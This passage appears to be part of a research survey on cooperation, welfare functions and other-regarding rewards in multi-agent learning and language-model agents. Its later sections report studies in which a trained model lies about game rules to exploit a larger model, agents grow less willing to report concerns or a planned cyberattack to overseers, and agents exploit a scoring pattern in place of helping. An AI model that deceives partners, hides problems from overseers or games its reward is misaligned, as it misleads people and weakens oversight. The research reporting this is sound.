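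Agreeing on a welfare function may not be enough if the players measure rewards in different units. Rescaling one player's rewards changed the thresholds for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and it can also change which outcome a welfare function ranks highest. Suppose a change of units triples player 2's payoffs in the concert game, so that Bach yields 4 and 3 and Stravinsky yields 2 and 6. Total welfare used to be higher for Bach but is now higher for Stravinsky, by 8 to 7. Maximising the lower payoff used to select Stravinsky and now selects Bach.

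If player 1's agent maximises the sum of the reported rewards, player 2's owner can get the concert it prefers by tripling the rewards it reports. Rival owners therefore each have a reason to inflate their agents' rewards.

The Nash welfare function avoids the problem because tripling one player's gains triples the product for every outcome, which leaves their order unchanged, so the coin toss still ranks first. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He et al., 2025) uses this property to build a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on arbitrary units. It starts from how much each player saves relative to the cost at which it would withdraw from the game. If the players' units are not comparable, the measure multiplies these savings. If they are comparable, it can also add them or use a formula that gives more weight to players with small savings. In a case study of Zurich's road network,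 estimates of efficiency under the same tolls differed substantially depending on the formula used.

However, a product requires a meaningful zero point. The logarithmic objective of Xu and colleagues has the same requirement, since adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying returns. In the running prisoner's dilemma with ordinary rewards, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when agents give a co-player's reward a third of the weight of their own. If we add 1 to every payoff and take logarithms, the required weight is 0.16. If we add 10 instead, it is 0.28. Using logarithms therefore makes the units irrelevant, but the result still depends on where zero lies.

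Because the Nash welfare function ignores units, it also discards real differences in scale between players. If one player loses three times as much as another from the same event, a designer who cares about total harm would want the agents to take that into account. A sum is the better choice for a designer who controls all the agents and knows what their rewards measure. A product is safer between rival owners, who can choose their own units, if they can agree on what each would get without a deal.

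## Learning failures: noisy credit, unequal burdens and unseen rewards

Even if a good outcome is the only equilibrium of the weighted game, agents may fail to learn it, or may reach it by leaving all the unpleasant work to a few of them. An agent learns from samples of its objective, and adding co-players' rewards makes those samples noisier. The agent also needs access to those rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but usually impossible outside one.

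### How co-players' luck enters the learning signal

Credit assignment means working out which of an agent's actions caused a later reward. A selfish learner has to separate the effects of its actions from chance variation in its own reward, and an other-regarding learner also has to do this for every co-player whose reward it counts.

Suppose an agent adds the rewards of n co-players to its own, each multiplied by a weight w. Suppose also that chance makes each player's reward vary independently with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent rewards add up, and multiplying a reward by w multiplies its variance by w². The variance of the agent's training reward is therefore

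σ² + n · w²σ² = (1 + nw²)σ²

This noise doesn't change the average direction of learning, but the agent needs more experience to find that direction. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 and its co-players split a gift of 3. With w = 1/2, cooperating raises the agent's objective by −1 + 3/2 = 0.5, however many co-players there are. To distinguish an effect of size d from noise of variance V, an agent has to try each action about 8V/d² times. (The difference in average results is then twice its standard error.) If σ² = 4, the numbers are:

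| | Variance of training reward | Effect of cooperating | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 4 | −1 | 32 |
| w = 1/2, 1 co-player | 5 | 0.5 | 160 |
| w = 1/2, 9 co-players | 13 | 0.5 | 416 |
| w = 1/2, 99 co-players | 103 | 0.5 | 3,296 |

A selfish agent in this game learns to defect about a hundred times faster than an agent with 99 co-players learns to cooperate. Averaging the co-players' rewards instead of adding them doesn't help, because it shrinks the benefit as much as the noise. A critic helps only with the part of those rewards that it can predict. If the co-players' rewards tend to rise and fall together, the noise grows even faster than the formula implies.

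Cooperation is easier to learn in large groups when each cooperative act benefits everyone. If a cooperator gave 3 to every co-player, the total benefit would grow in proportion to n, while the typical size of the noise would grow only with the square root of n.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured gradient noise in a one-step congestion game where all agents share one cost. The variance of an agent's gradient rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers. With two agents, two standard policy-gradient methods did as well as Yang and Liu's, but with ten agents their cost was about three times as high. Yang and Liu's method adds a signal showing whether an agent's action moves the system towards a state known to be efficient, such as a balanced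 load across servers. It works well where engineers have a model of that state, but nobody has one for most social dilemmas.

A more general remedy is to reward each agent for the difference between the group's actual reward and what the group would have earned without that agent. If co-players' luck is the same in both cases, it cancels out. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tested an estimate of this difference on teams of language models. The estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as a shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times as noisy with nine. In the nine-agent teams, copies of a model trained on this estimate beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, a different low-noise signal brought no improvement, which suggests that such noise matters mainly in larger groups.

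### Why sharing everything can be worse than sharing half

Noise from co-players makes it harder for an agent to learn what benefits itself. In a group of seven, an agent with w = 1 has seven times the noise variance of a selfish one, so by the formula above it needs seven times the experience to learn how to find apples for itself. At w = 0.5, it needs 2.5 times as much experience as a selfish agent. But cleaning the river benefits others, and that benefit counts for more as w rises, so an agent with w = 1 needs 30% less experience to learn to clean than one with w = 0.5. The best weight may therefore lie between selfishness and equal concern.

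Guo and colleagues found such a peak in Clean Up, but not in Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them away:

| Value of a co-player's reward relative to one's own | Clean Up: total return | Gift Refinement: total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 342 |
| 1 | 970 | 505 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier in Clean Up. This is plausible, but a common reward also encourages free riding, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from noisy credit assignment. The exact position of the peak is also uncertain because results at 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely between runs. In Gift Refinement, the temptation to keep tokens evidently matters more than any noise.

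Extremely altruistic agents can also leave rewards uncollected. In the open version of Commons Harvest, agents with a target angle of 90° left about 38 apples on the map and earned a total return of 255, while agents trained on a common reward left 24 and earned 420. Guo and colleagues observed that some of the 90° agents avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and that in extreme cases nobody picked any.

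### Free riders and full-time cleaners

Researchers call an agent lazy if it contributes little but still receives the shared reward. Once its co-players do most of the work, its own extra effort barely raises the total, and noise can easily hide the improvement. Wei and colleagues give laziness as a reason not to train agents only on the group's total return. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes the same problem among language models.

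The reverse can also happen, with some agents doing all the unrewarded work. Suppose two agents get 10 apples between them if exactly one of them cleans, and none otherwise. If they clean with probabilities x and y, their expected total is 10[x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)], and its slope in x is 10(1 − 2y). When y is slightly above 1/2, the first agent learns to clean less, which gives the second a reason to clean more. Eventually one agent only cleans and the other only harvests. This arrangement gives the highest possible total, so agents with a shared objective have no reason to change it, although the cleaner gets nothing. Taking turns would produce the same total, but the agents would need a way to agree on whose turn it is.

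Specialists can also fail when the group changes. McKee and colleagues warn that agents trained on shared rewards may do the same job whoever else is present. If 10 agents in a population of 30 always clean and the rest never do, about 11% of randomly drawn groups of five contain no cleaner.

The unfairness of specialisation depends on whether the cleaner receives a share of the harvesters' rewards, as the full-time cleaner did in the reward-exchange experiments of Willis and colleagues. Suppose six agents harvest 100 apples each while a seventh cleans, and every agent keeps a quarter of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. The cleaner ends up with 75 and each harvester with 87.5. If the agents instead valued each other's rewards without transferring any, the cleaner's material payoff would be 0 and each harvester's would be 100.

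### Measures that reveal an unequal division

Because a total return hides how the agents divide it, Mohamed and colleagues also report the lowest return and a form of Nash welfare based on the geometric mean. For N agents with returns Rᵢ that are zero or positive, they calculate it as

exp[(1/N) · Σ ln(1 + Rᵢ)] − 1

If everyone earns the same, the Nash welfare equals that amount. If the total is fixed, it falls as the division becomes less equal. These are the results for four invented groups of five agents:

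| Returns | Total | Median | Lowest | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 each | 1,600 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Four with 400, one with 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 0 | 120 |
| Three with 533, two with 0 | 1,600 | 533 | 0 | 42 |
| 20 each | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The median, which McKee and colleagues used, gives the highest score to the group with two unrewarded workers, because the middle agent is one of the three that benefit. The lowest return shows when an agent receives nothing, but it ranks a group where everyone has low returns above a much more productive one with a single unrewarded worker. Nash welfare reflects both how much the group produces and how the returns are divided. The added 1 makes this form depend on the units, and some games need an adjustment for negative returns.

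These measures also require each agent's average over many episodes, because in a single episode, a group that takes turns at a costly job looks like one where the same agent always does it.

In Clean Up, Mohamed and colleagues' five prosocial agents had a Nash welfare of only 70, despite their high total return. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. In Commons Harvest, one of seven prosocial agents collected about 560 of the group's 657 apples. Nash welfare was 6, compared with 30 for selfish agents.

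Agents can achieve high Nash welfare without concern for others. The highest score in Commons Harvest, 42, came from agents that ignored their co-players and learned from a rescaled version of their own reward.

### Estimating a co-player's reward from one's own

Nearly all the other-regarding agents discussed so far read their co-players' true rewards during training, but some co-players, such as people, have no reward signal that a machine can read. Mohamed and colleagues (2026) therefore propose self-referenced preferences, in which an agent judges a co-player's situation by what it would have earned itself in the same position.

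Each agent learns as follows:

1. It fits a model of its own reward, f(o, a, o′), where o is what it saw, a is what it did and o′ is what it saw next. It keeps a store of its past rewarded experiences, so an agent that now only cleans doesn't forget what an apple is worth.
2. It applies the model to each co-player's observations and actions, which gives an estimate of the co-player's reward.
3. It adds these estimates into running totals that stand in for the true totals in a prosocial, social value orientation or inequity-averse preference.
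4. It uses the result either in its own training reward or directly in its policy update.

In the policy-update version, the agent's reward and critic V stay selfish. At each step, the agent asks how much better things went for co-player j than its own critic expected:

δⱼ = r̂ⱼ + γV(oⱼ′) − V(oⱼ)

Here r̂ⱼ is the estimated reward and γ the discount factor. The agent combines these differences over time into a score for each co-player. An agent with a prosocial preference then adds the average score, multiplied by a weight, to its own advantage. For instance, when an agent strips a patch of apples, its co-players' positions become less valuable, so their scores fall and the action gets less credit.

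When the reward includes estimates, the agent can also add its critic's value for the co-player's next position, which Mohamed and colleagues call a look-ahead. Running totals make a cleaner look poor even when apples are about to grow, which is probably why agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating. The look-ahead makes the gap look smaller by crediting the cleaner with the apples it can expect.

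The method still requires a lot of shared information during training, when each agent receives every co-player's observations and actions. After training, each agent needs only its own observations.

### Results in three games

In this version of Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever at the same time, and each loses 1 for doing so. Every agent at the door then gets 10, so the best total is 17. Selfish learners never learned to open the door. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 both with true rewards and with estimates and the look-ahead. Prosocial agents that used estimates in the policy update averaged 15.7, but those that put their estimates in the reward without a look-ahead stayed at 0. They had never reached the door, so their reward models had no example of the reward there.

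The same three agents always pulled the lever, so they lost 1 in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, which reduced the value of an agent's own gains if it had been ahead. For inequity-averse agents, this raised the lowest average return from −1 to 1.27, but the total return fell from 17 to about 13. The agents now shared the job but didn't coordinate it. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, and if they chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull it only 18% of the time. Replacing the ledger's estimates with true returns didn't help in a similar test, so the agents mainly lacked a way to agree on whose turn it was.

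**Clean Up.** The table compares the best self-referenced agents with agents that used true rewards:

| Preference | Rewards used | Total return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | True | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosocial | Estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
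| Social value orientation | Estimated | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |

The inequity-averse agents with estimates each took about a fifth of the apples and shared the cleaning. In the other two self-referenced groups, the two poorest agents still did most of the cleaning but got some apples.

These differences don't show that hiding rewards makes agents fairer, because the agents being compared also differed in other ways. The prosocial and social value orientation agents with estimated rewards applied the social term in the policy update, while the agents with true rewards always applied it in the reward. When prosocial agents used estimates in the reward, their poorest member again earned nothing and their Nash welfare was 85, close to the 70 of agents with true rewards. Most of the gain therefore comes from where the social term enters learning. In the inequity-averse comparison, only the agents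 with estimates had the look-ahead. The results do show that agents can sustain cooperation in Clean Up without seeing each other's rewards.

**Commons Harvest.** Self-referenced agents did less well here. Prosocial agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update collected 416 apples, twice as many as selfish agents but far fewer than the 657 collected by agents that used true rewards. They divided the apples more evenly, with a Nash welfare of 36 against 6. Mohamed and colleagues think the reward model was weakest in this game because the fine of 50 dominated what it learned. When prosocial agents used the estimates in the reward instead, their average total was −1,604, with huge differences between runs.

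The policy update averages over the co-players, so an action's effect on any one of them counts for less as the group grows. With twelve agents, the prosocial version no longer worked in Escape Room.

The look-ahead failed in Clean Up when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 area. Inequity-averse agents that used it harvested nothing, while prosocial agents that used reward estimates in the policy update harvested about as much as before. The inequity-averse agents' reward estimates were still almost perfectly correlated with the true rewards, and adding the look-ahead to agents given the true rewards also reduced their harvest to nothing. However, the critic now had to value a co-player's position in a part of the map that the agent couldn't see, and the agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

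### When agents value things differently

A self-referenced agent, which estimates others' rewards using a model of its own, is accurate only if the same events reward everyone equally. To test unequal rewards, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 to the rest. A self-referenced agent then overestimates or underestimates what an apple is worth to some of its co-players.

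Self-referenced agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents with true rewards, and total returns were similar. With the prosocial preference, the poorest self-referenced agent earned 101 and the poorest agent with true rewards earned 1. The corresponding returns were 224 and 117 with inequity aversion, and 121 and 16 with social value orientation.

But this test was too easy to show whether the wrong estimates do harm, because even agents with true rewards didn't clearly act on the difference between agents that get 1 per apple and those that get 2. To maximise total reward, the agents that get 1 would do the cleaning and leave the apples to the others. To equalise rewards, the agents that get 2 would eat fewer apples. No group clearly did either. In every group, the two kinds of agent ate about the same number of apples, so those that get 2 per apple ended up with about twice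 the return.

The danger is greater when different events reward different agents. If a co-player gets nothing from apples and needs something else, an agent that judges by its own experience will keep providing apples and record this as a benefit. Mohamed and colleagues suggest correcting the agent's estimates by watching what co-players choose, but they haven't tested this.

### Seeing a need without a reason to help

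An accurate estimate of a co-player's situation doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to help. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with agents that learn to keep their energy close to a target level. In the simplest version, one agent controls all the food and can eat it or pass it on, while its partner can only wait. Yoshida and Man compared agents that could see their partner's energy with agents whose own objective included it. The objective of these coupled agents was to reduce

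D = D_own + 0.5 · D_partner

where each D measures how far an agent's energy is from its target. This corresponds to a weight of α = 1/3.

Uncoupled agents, which had no stake in their partner's need, did not learn to share food, whether or not they could see that need. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy shared food indiscriminately, while those that could see it shared more often when their partner needed food.

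As with self-referenced rewards, the agents could also work out their partner's state from their own experience. Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward expression that depended on its energy. An agent learned to read its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. In a game where one agent had to carry food across a grid, both agents survived for about 350 steps when the carrier only observed its partner, 2,150 when it was only coupled to its partner, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it was coupled to its partner and also observed it.

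In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) reproduced the contrast in a simpler agent that plans with fixed rules instead of learning. In a one-step game, the agent passed its only food to a needier partner when it weighted the partner's distress at more than about 0.91 times its own. This is close to the threshold c/b = 1 for a gift where the giver loses as much as the recipient gains. In a longer task, the agent stopped helping when the coupling was removed or when it was fed the wrong partner's energy. When staying alive used more energy, no weight Sanyal tried led to a rescue in time.

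The negative result follows partly from the setup. As Sanyal points out, without coupling the partner's state can't affect how this agent scores its plans. The partners in the food-sharing games also can't return a favour. A selfish agent may well use what it observes to cooperate with a co-player that reciprocates, but it has no such reason to help one that can't.

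## Language-model agents trained on collective rewards

Most of the agents described so far started with random behaviour and had to learn to cooperate from rewards. A language model starts with habits from human text and from earlier training to be helpful, so it often cooperates before any training on games. It can also reason in words before acting and play an unfamiliar game from a description of the rules. Training it to give weight to its co-players' success may therefore change how it behaves in situations the training never covered.

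Reasoning in words doesn't by itself make a model generous. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied self-interested language-model agents that can publicly praise or criticise each other. Reasoning models cooperated when the information and payoffs made cooperation worthwhile, but a selfish player who understood the game would also do this.

### Individual rewards lead to greedy play

Piche and colleagues tested whether a model's cooperative habits survive training on individual rewards. They used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games. To keep the models from recalling the prisoner's dilemma, they removed its name and called the actions A and B. Every model's average reward in the dilemma started above the level of mutual defection, then gradually fell to it. Individually rewarded models also ended up greedy in the other two games.

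One of these games, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Both players send a message and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. When both ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. When the player with the losing hand asks for none and the other asks for all ten, the coins are worth 100 and the average is 50.

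The individually rewarded models told each other their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins. A small weight on the co-player's reward would have been enough to prevent this. When a player with the losing hand asks for nothing, it gives up 5 and its co-player gains 50, so the threshold weight c/(b + c) is only 1/11.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to α = 0.5. The table compares these agents with individually rewarded agents and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment, which teaches selfish agents to reciprocate. The figures are average payoffs per round over eight training runs.

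| First agent, second agent | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Both Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Summed reward, individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A designer who controls both agents does best by training them on the summed reward. But against a greedy partner, a summed-reward agent earns 10 less than a greedy agent would in its place. The partner earns 50.6, only slightly more than the 49.9 it would earn by cooperating, but it has no reason to change because the summed-reward agent cooperates unconditionally. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment earns only 1.3 less than a greedy agent would in the same position.

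Returns in Trust-and-Split depend heavily on the luck of the hands, so Piche and colleagues compared each game only with others that had the same random events. With this step, agents trained by Advantage Alignment averaged 41.3 with each other, compared with 27.0 without it. An untrained model told to reciprocate did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the other two games. The training method may need adjusting for each model. When Piche and colleagues applied their Qwen settings to Olmo 3, another small model, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed answers.

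### Exploiting and steering a language model

Cooperative habits can make a model easy to exploit, even by a much smaller opponent. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. In some conversations it claimed that scissors beat rock, to make it seem that it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. GPT-OSS-120B was using low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have exposed the lie. An agent that wants to give coins to whoever values them most has to know who that is, and a selfish co-player has a reason to mislead it.

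A partner that is still learning can be vulnerable in another way, because its co-player can influence what it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its behaviour after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, using its total reward from all of them, so it could learn to give up reward early if this changed its partner's behaviour in ways that increased the shaper's reward later. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, but giving an ordinary learner a similar summary did not produce the same effect.

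| Game | Two ordinary learners: average each | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally withdrew most of the rest. The co-player ended up earning less than it would have from mutual defection. It may have stopped trying other actions, like the agent in Escape Room that kept holding the lever after the payments ended. In Stag Hunt, the same selfish method helped both players, because the shaper earned the most when its partner hunted stag too.

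Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's reward in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. All runs reached mutual cooperation, and the co-player averaged 2.86. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the Nash equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects. A bonus for mutual cooperation is therefore safer for teaching a selfish learner to cooperate, because the shaper still does better by defecting against a defector, whereas a summed payoff makes it cooperate anyway.

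### One reward for a whole organisation

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. They share files and a message board. Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, scientific research and betting markets, with a time limit that made it useful to divide the work.

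The team's reward is the sum of everything its agents earn from the environment:

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

where rₖ,ₜ is the reward that agent k receives at step t. For most environments, the training algorithm compares this total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. If a team earns 70 and the group averages 50, the algorithm reinforces everything that all of its agents wrote. An agent that contributed nothing gets the same credit as the others, so the method does nothing to discourage lazy agents. There are also small penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the task allows.

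Despite this crude credit assignment, the teams' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Later offers were often more specific. In a betting task, for example, a specialist looked for a model that a teammate was supposed to be building, found nothing, and wrote to ask about progress and offer help.

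None of this help required an agent to sacrifice anything, because teammates share one total, so an agent that helps another is pursuing its own training objective. To investigate whether the model would help when payoffs are separate, Zarov and colleagues placed copies of it in games it had not trained on.

### Cooperation that depends on trust

In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49% of their endowment at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. From step 150 on, agents still started generously but gave less as the game went on. In 71% of these runs nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

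Agents with enough concern for each other would have kept contributing through the last round, even without punishment. The later agents behaved more like conditional cooperators.

Results in a Stag Hunt also got worse. Six of eight agents had to hunt the stag for the hunt to succeed, while choosing hare guaranteed a payoff. The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. Agents wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not more about self-interest. In one game, after half the group chose stag and the hunt failed, agents reasoned that too few others would join them.

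This decline is weak evidence of selfishness, since even an agent that cares about its partner should choose hare if it expects the hunt to fail. Part of the training may also have encouraged caution directly. In environments where agents try to increase their long-term wealth, Zarov and colleagues used an objective that makes the model more averse to heavy losses. They didn't test whether this affected the model's choices in the Stag Hunt.

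Agents did manage a shared fishery well at every stage of training. They asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the fish stock never collapsed. But the game gives agents the quota, so they don't have to work out a sustainable limit themselves, as they do in Commons Harvest.

### Their own team and everyone else

In another test, agents could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against a rival team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight agents in both teams. At step 50, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the rival team and kept 20%, so about a quarter went to their own team. Spending against the rival fell to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12% late in training. Agents kept most of the freed tokens or gave them to their own team. The common pool never received more than 1% of the tokens.

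Training therefore made agents less hostile to outsiders, but not generous to them. The agents already neglected the common pool at step 50, so training didn't create that neglect.

In the self-sacrifice test, a single group of eight agents was trapped with too little air. Two had to leave and die for the other six to survive. Through step 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs. Training also reduced needless deaths, those beyond the two required, from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. The groups often drew lots, and the share of chosen agents that complied rose from 61% to a peak of 77%, then fell to 68%.

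At step 200, two of 30 runs ended in disaster. Most of the agents chosen by lot declined to leave, no other agent volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven agents still aboard. One chosen agent first offered to leave if the group agreed, but on the last day it decided to stay. The lottery was not binding, so each agent could leave the decision to the others.

These agents were willing to make large sacrifices for a group, at least in a story where death had no effect on their training reward. They were already doing so at step 50, so the behaviour may come largely from earlier training.

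Agents also became less likely to alert people outside the group. In one scenario, they could take control from a human committee, but none did. At step 50, agents in every run reported at least one concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 they did so in at most 7% of runs. In another scenario, agents kept refusing when fellow agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, but the share of runs in which one reported the plan fell from 77% to 0%. A third scenario, about a falsified safety report, showed no lasting decline. The share of agents that told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, returned to its original level, and ended at 53%. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

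### Teamwork or general concern

The results are better explained by good teamwork than by general concern for others. Help became more common where it raised the team's reward, while cooperation between agents with separate payoffs depended on trust or punishment. This is unsurprising, because an agent that wants its teammates to do well and one that only wants a high score act the same way in this training and so receive the same reward. Separating the two would require training on choices where helping others, including some outside the team, lowers the agent's own reward.

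However, the experiments can't establish that the shared reward caused the changes. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the same model on individual tasks in the same environments, and reinforcement learning of any kind might have made it more cautious or more sensitive to incentives. The results also come from a single training run, and some of the trends reversed partway through. In the public goods game, for example, the model would have seemed to be growing more generous if training had stopped at step 100.

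### Better team scores with less help

Even within a team, a shared reward can remove helpful behaviour if agents find another way to succeed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a safe local reward, and the partner can then post a warning.

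Malenfant first tested what models do without further training. The other player followed a script, so the team succeeded if and only if the model helped. Team success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a stated share, and the local reward was worth 0.35. Helping therefore paid off for the model only if

share of team reward > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, for instance, the model needed a share above 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013. Anthropic's Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

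Fable 5 didn't keep this up when both players chose freely. It looked up the other agent's hazard in 56% of cases when there was no fee but in only 6% when the fee was 0.15, and the team never succeeded. A model's apparent concern for others can therefore depend heavily on how the game is set up.

Malenfant then had models improve their own instructions by reviewing past attempts and their scores, which combined both agents' results with a reward for team success. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which agents looked up each other's hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In these training games, the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one, so the agents learned to avoid it without help.

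This happened because guessing the unsafe option scored higher than helping. If both agents help each other with a fee of 0.10, the score is 0.15 for correct choices plus 0.50 for team success minus the fee, or 0.55. If they can guess the unsafe option, they also keep the local reward of 0.35 and avoid the fee, which raises the score to 1. The shortcut benefited both agents, so taking it was not a sign of selfishness. But when Malenfant removed the pattern that let them guess, team success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to 0%.

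A different training method, CREDIT, kept the agents helping. It compares pairs of games that look the same but have different hidden hazards, and gives credit for looking up a hazard only if the information improves the result. The agents continued to look up hazards under all three patterns, although the smaller models often failed to use the warnings they received.

### Training a preference that carries over

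Designers can also reward a model directly for moral choices or train it on examples of them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses examples. It calculates the best decisions in a prisoner's dilemma for a selfish player and for one with *Homo moralis* preferences, which give weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It then trains a separate copy of GPT-4o to imitate each player. This method doesn't need rewards from live co-players, but the examples come from a single type of game.

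Good behavior in games similar to the training games is weak evidence that an agent has learned a general concern for others. *MoralReason* (2025) makes this objection to earlier work in which models trained with moral rewards behaved similarly in other matrix games. The test games were so close to the training games, and the training so long, that the models may not have learned a general principle.

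*Pedagogical Games* (2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer. Language models trained with explicit moral rewards on games described only in numbers took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. The reduction occurred only when the training games were repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the models' ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs of players did not carry over. This may be because a model can do well in a pair by learning how to respond to one partner, while in a public goods game its choices affect several players at once.
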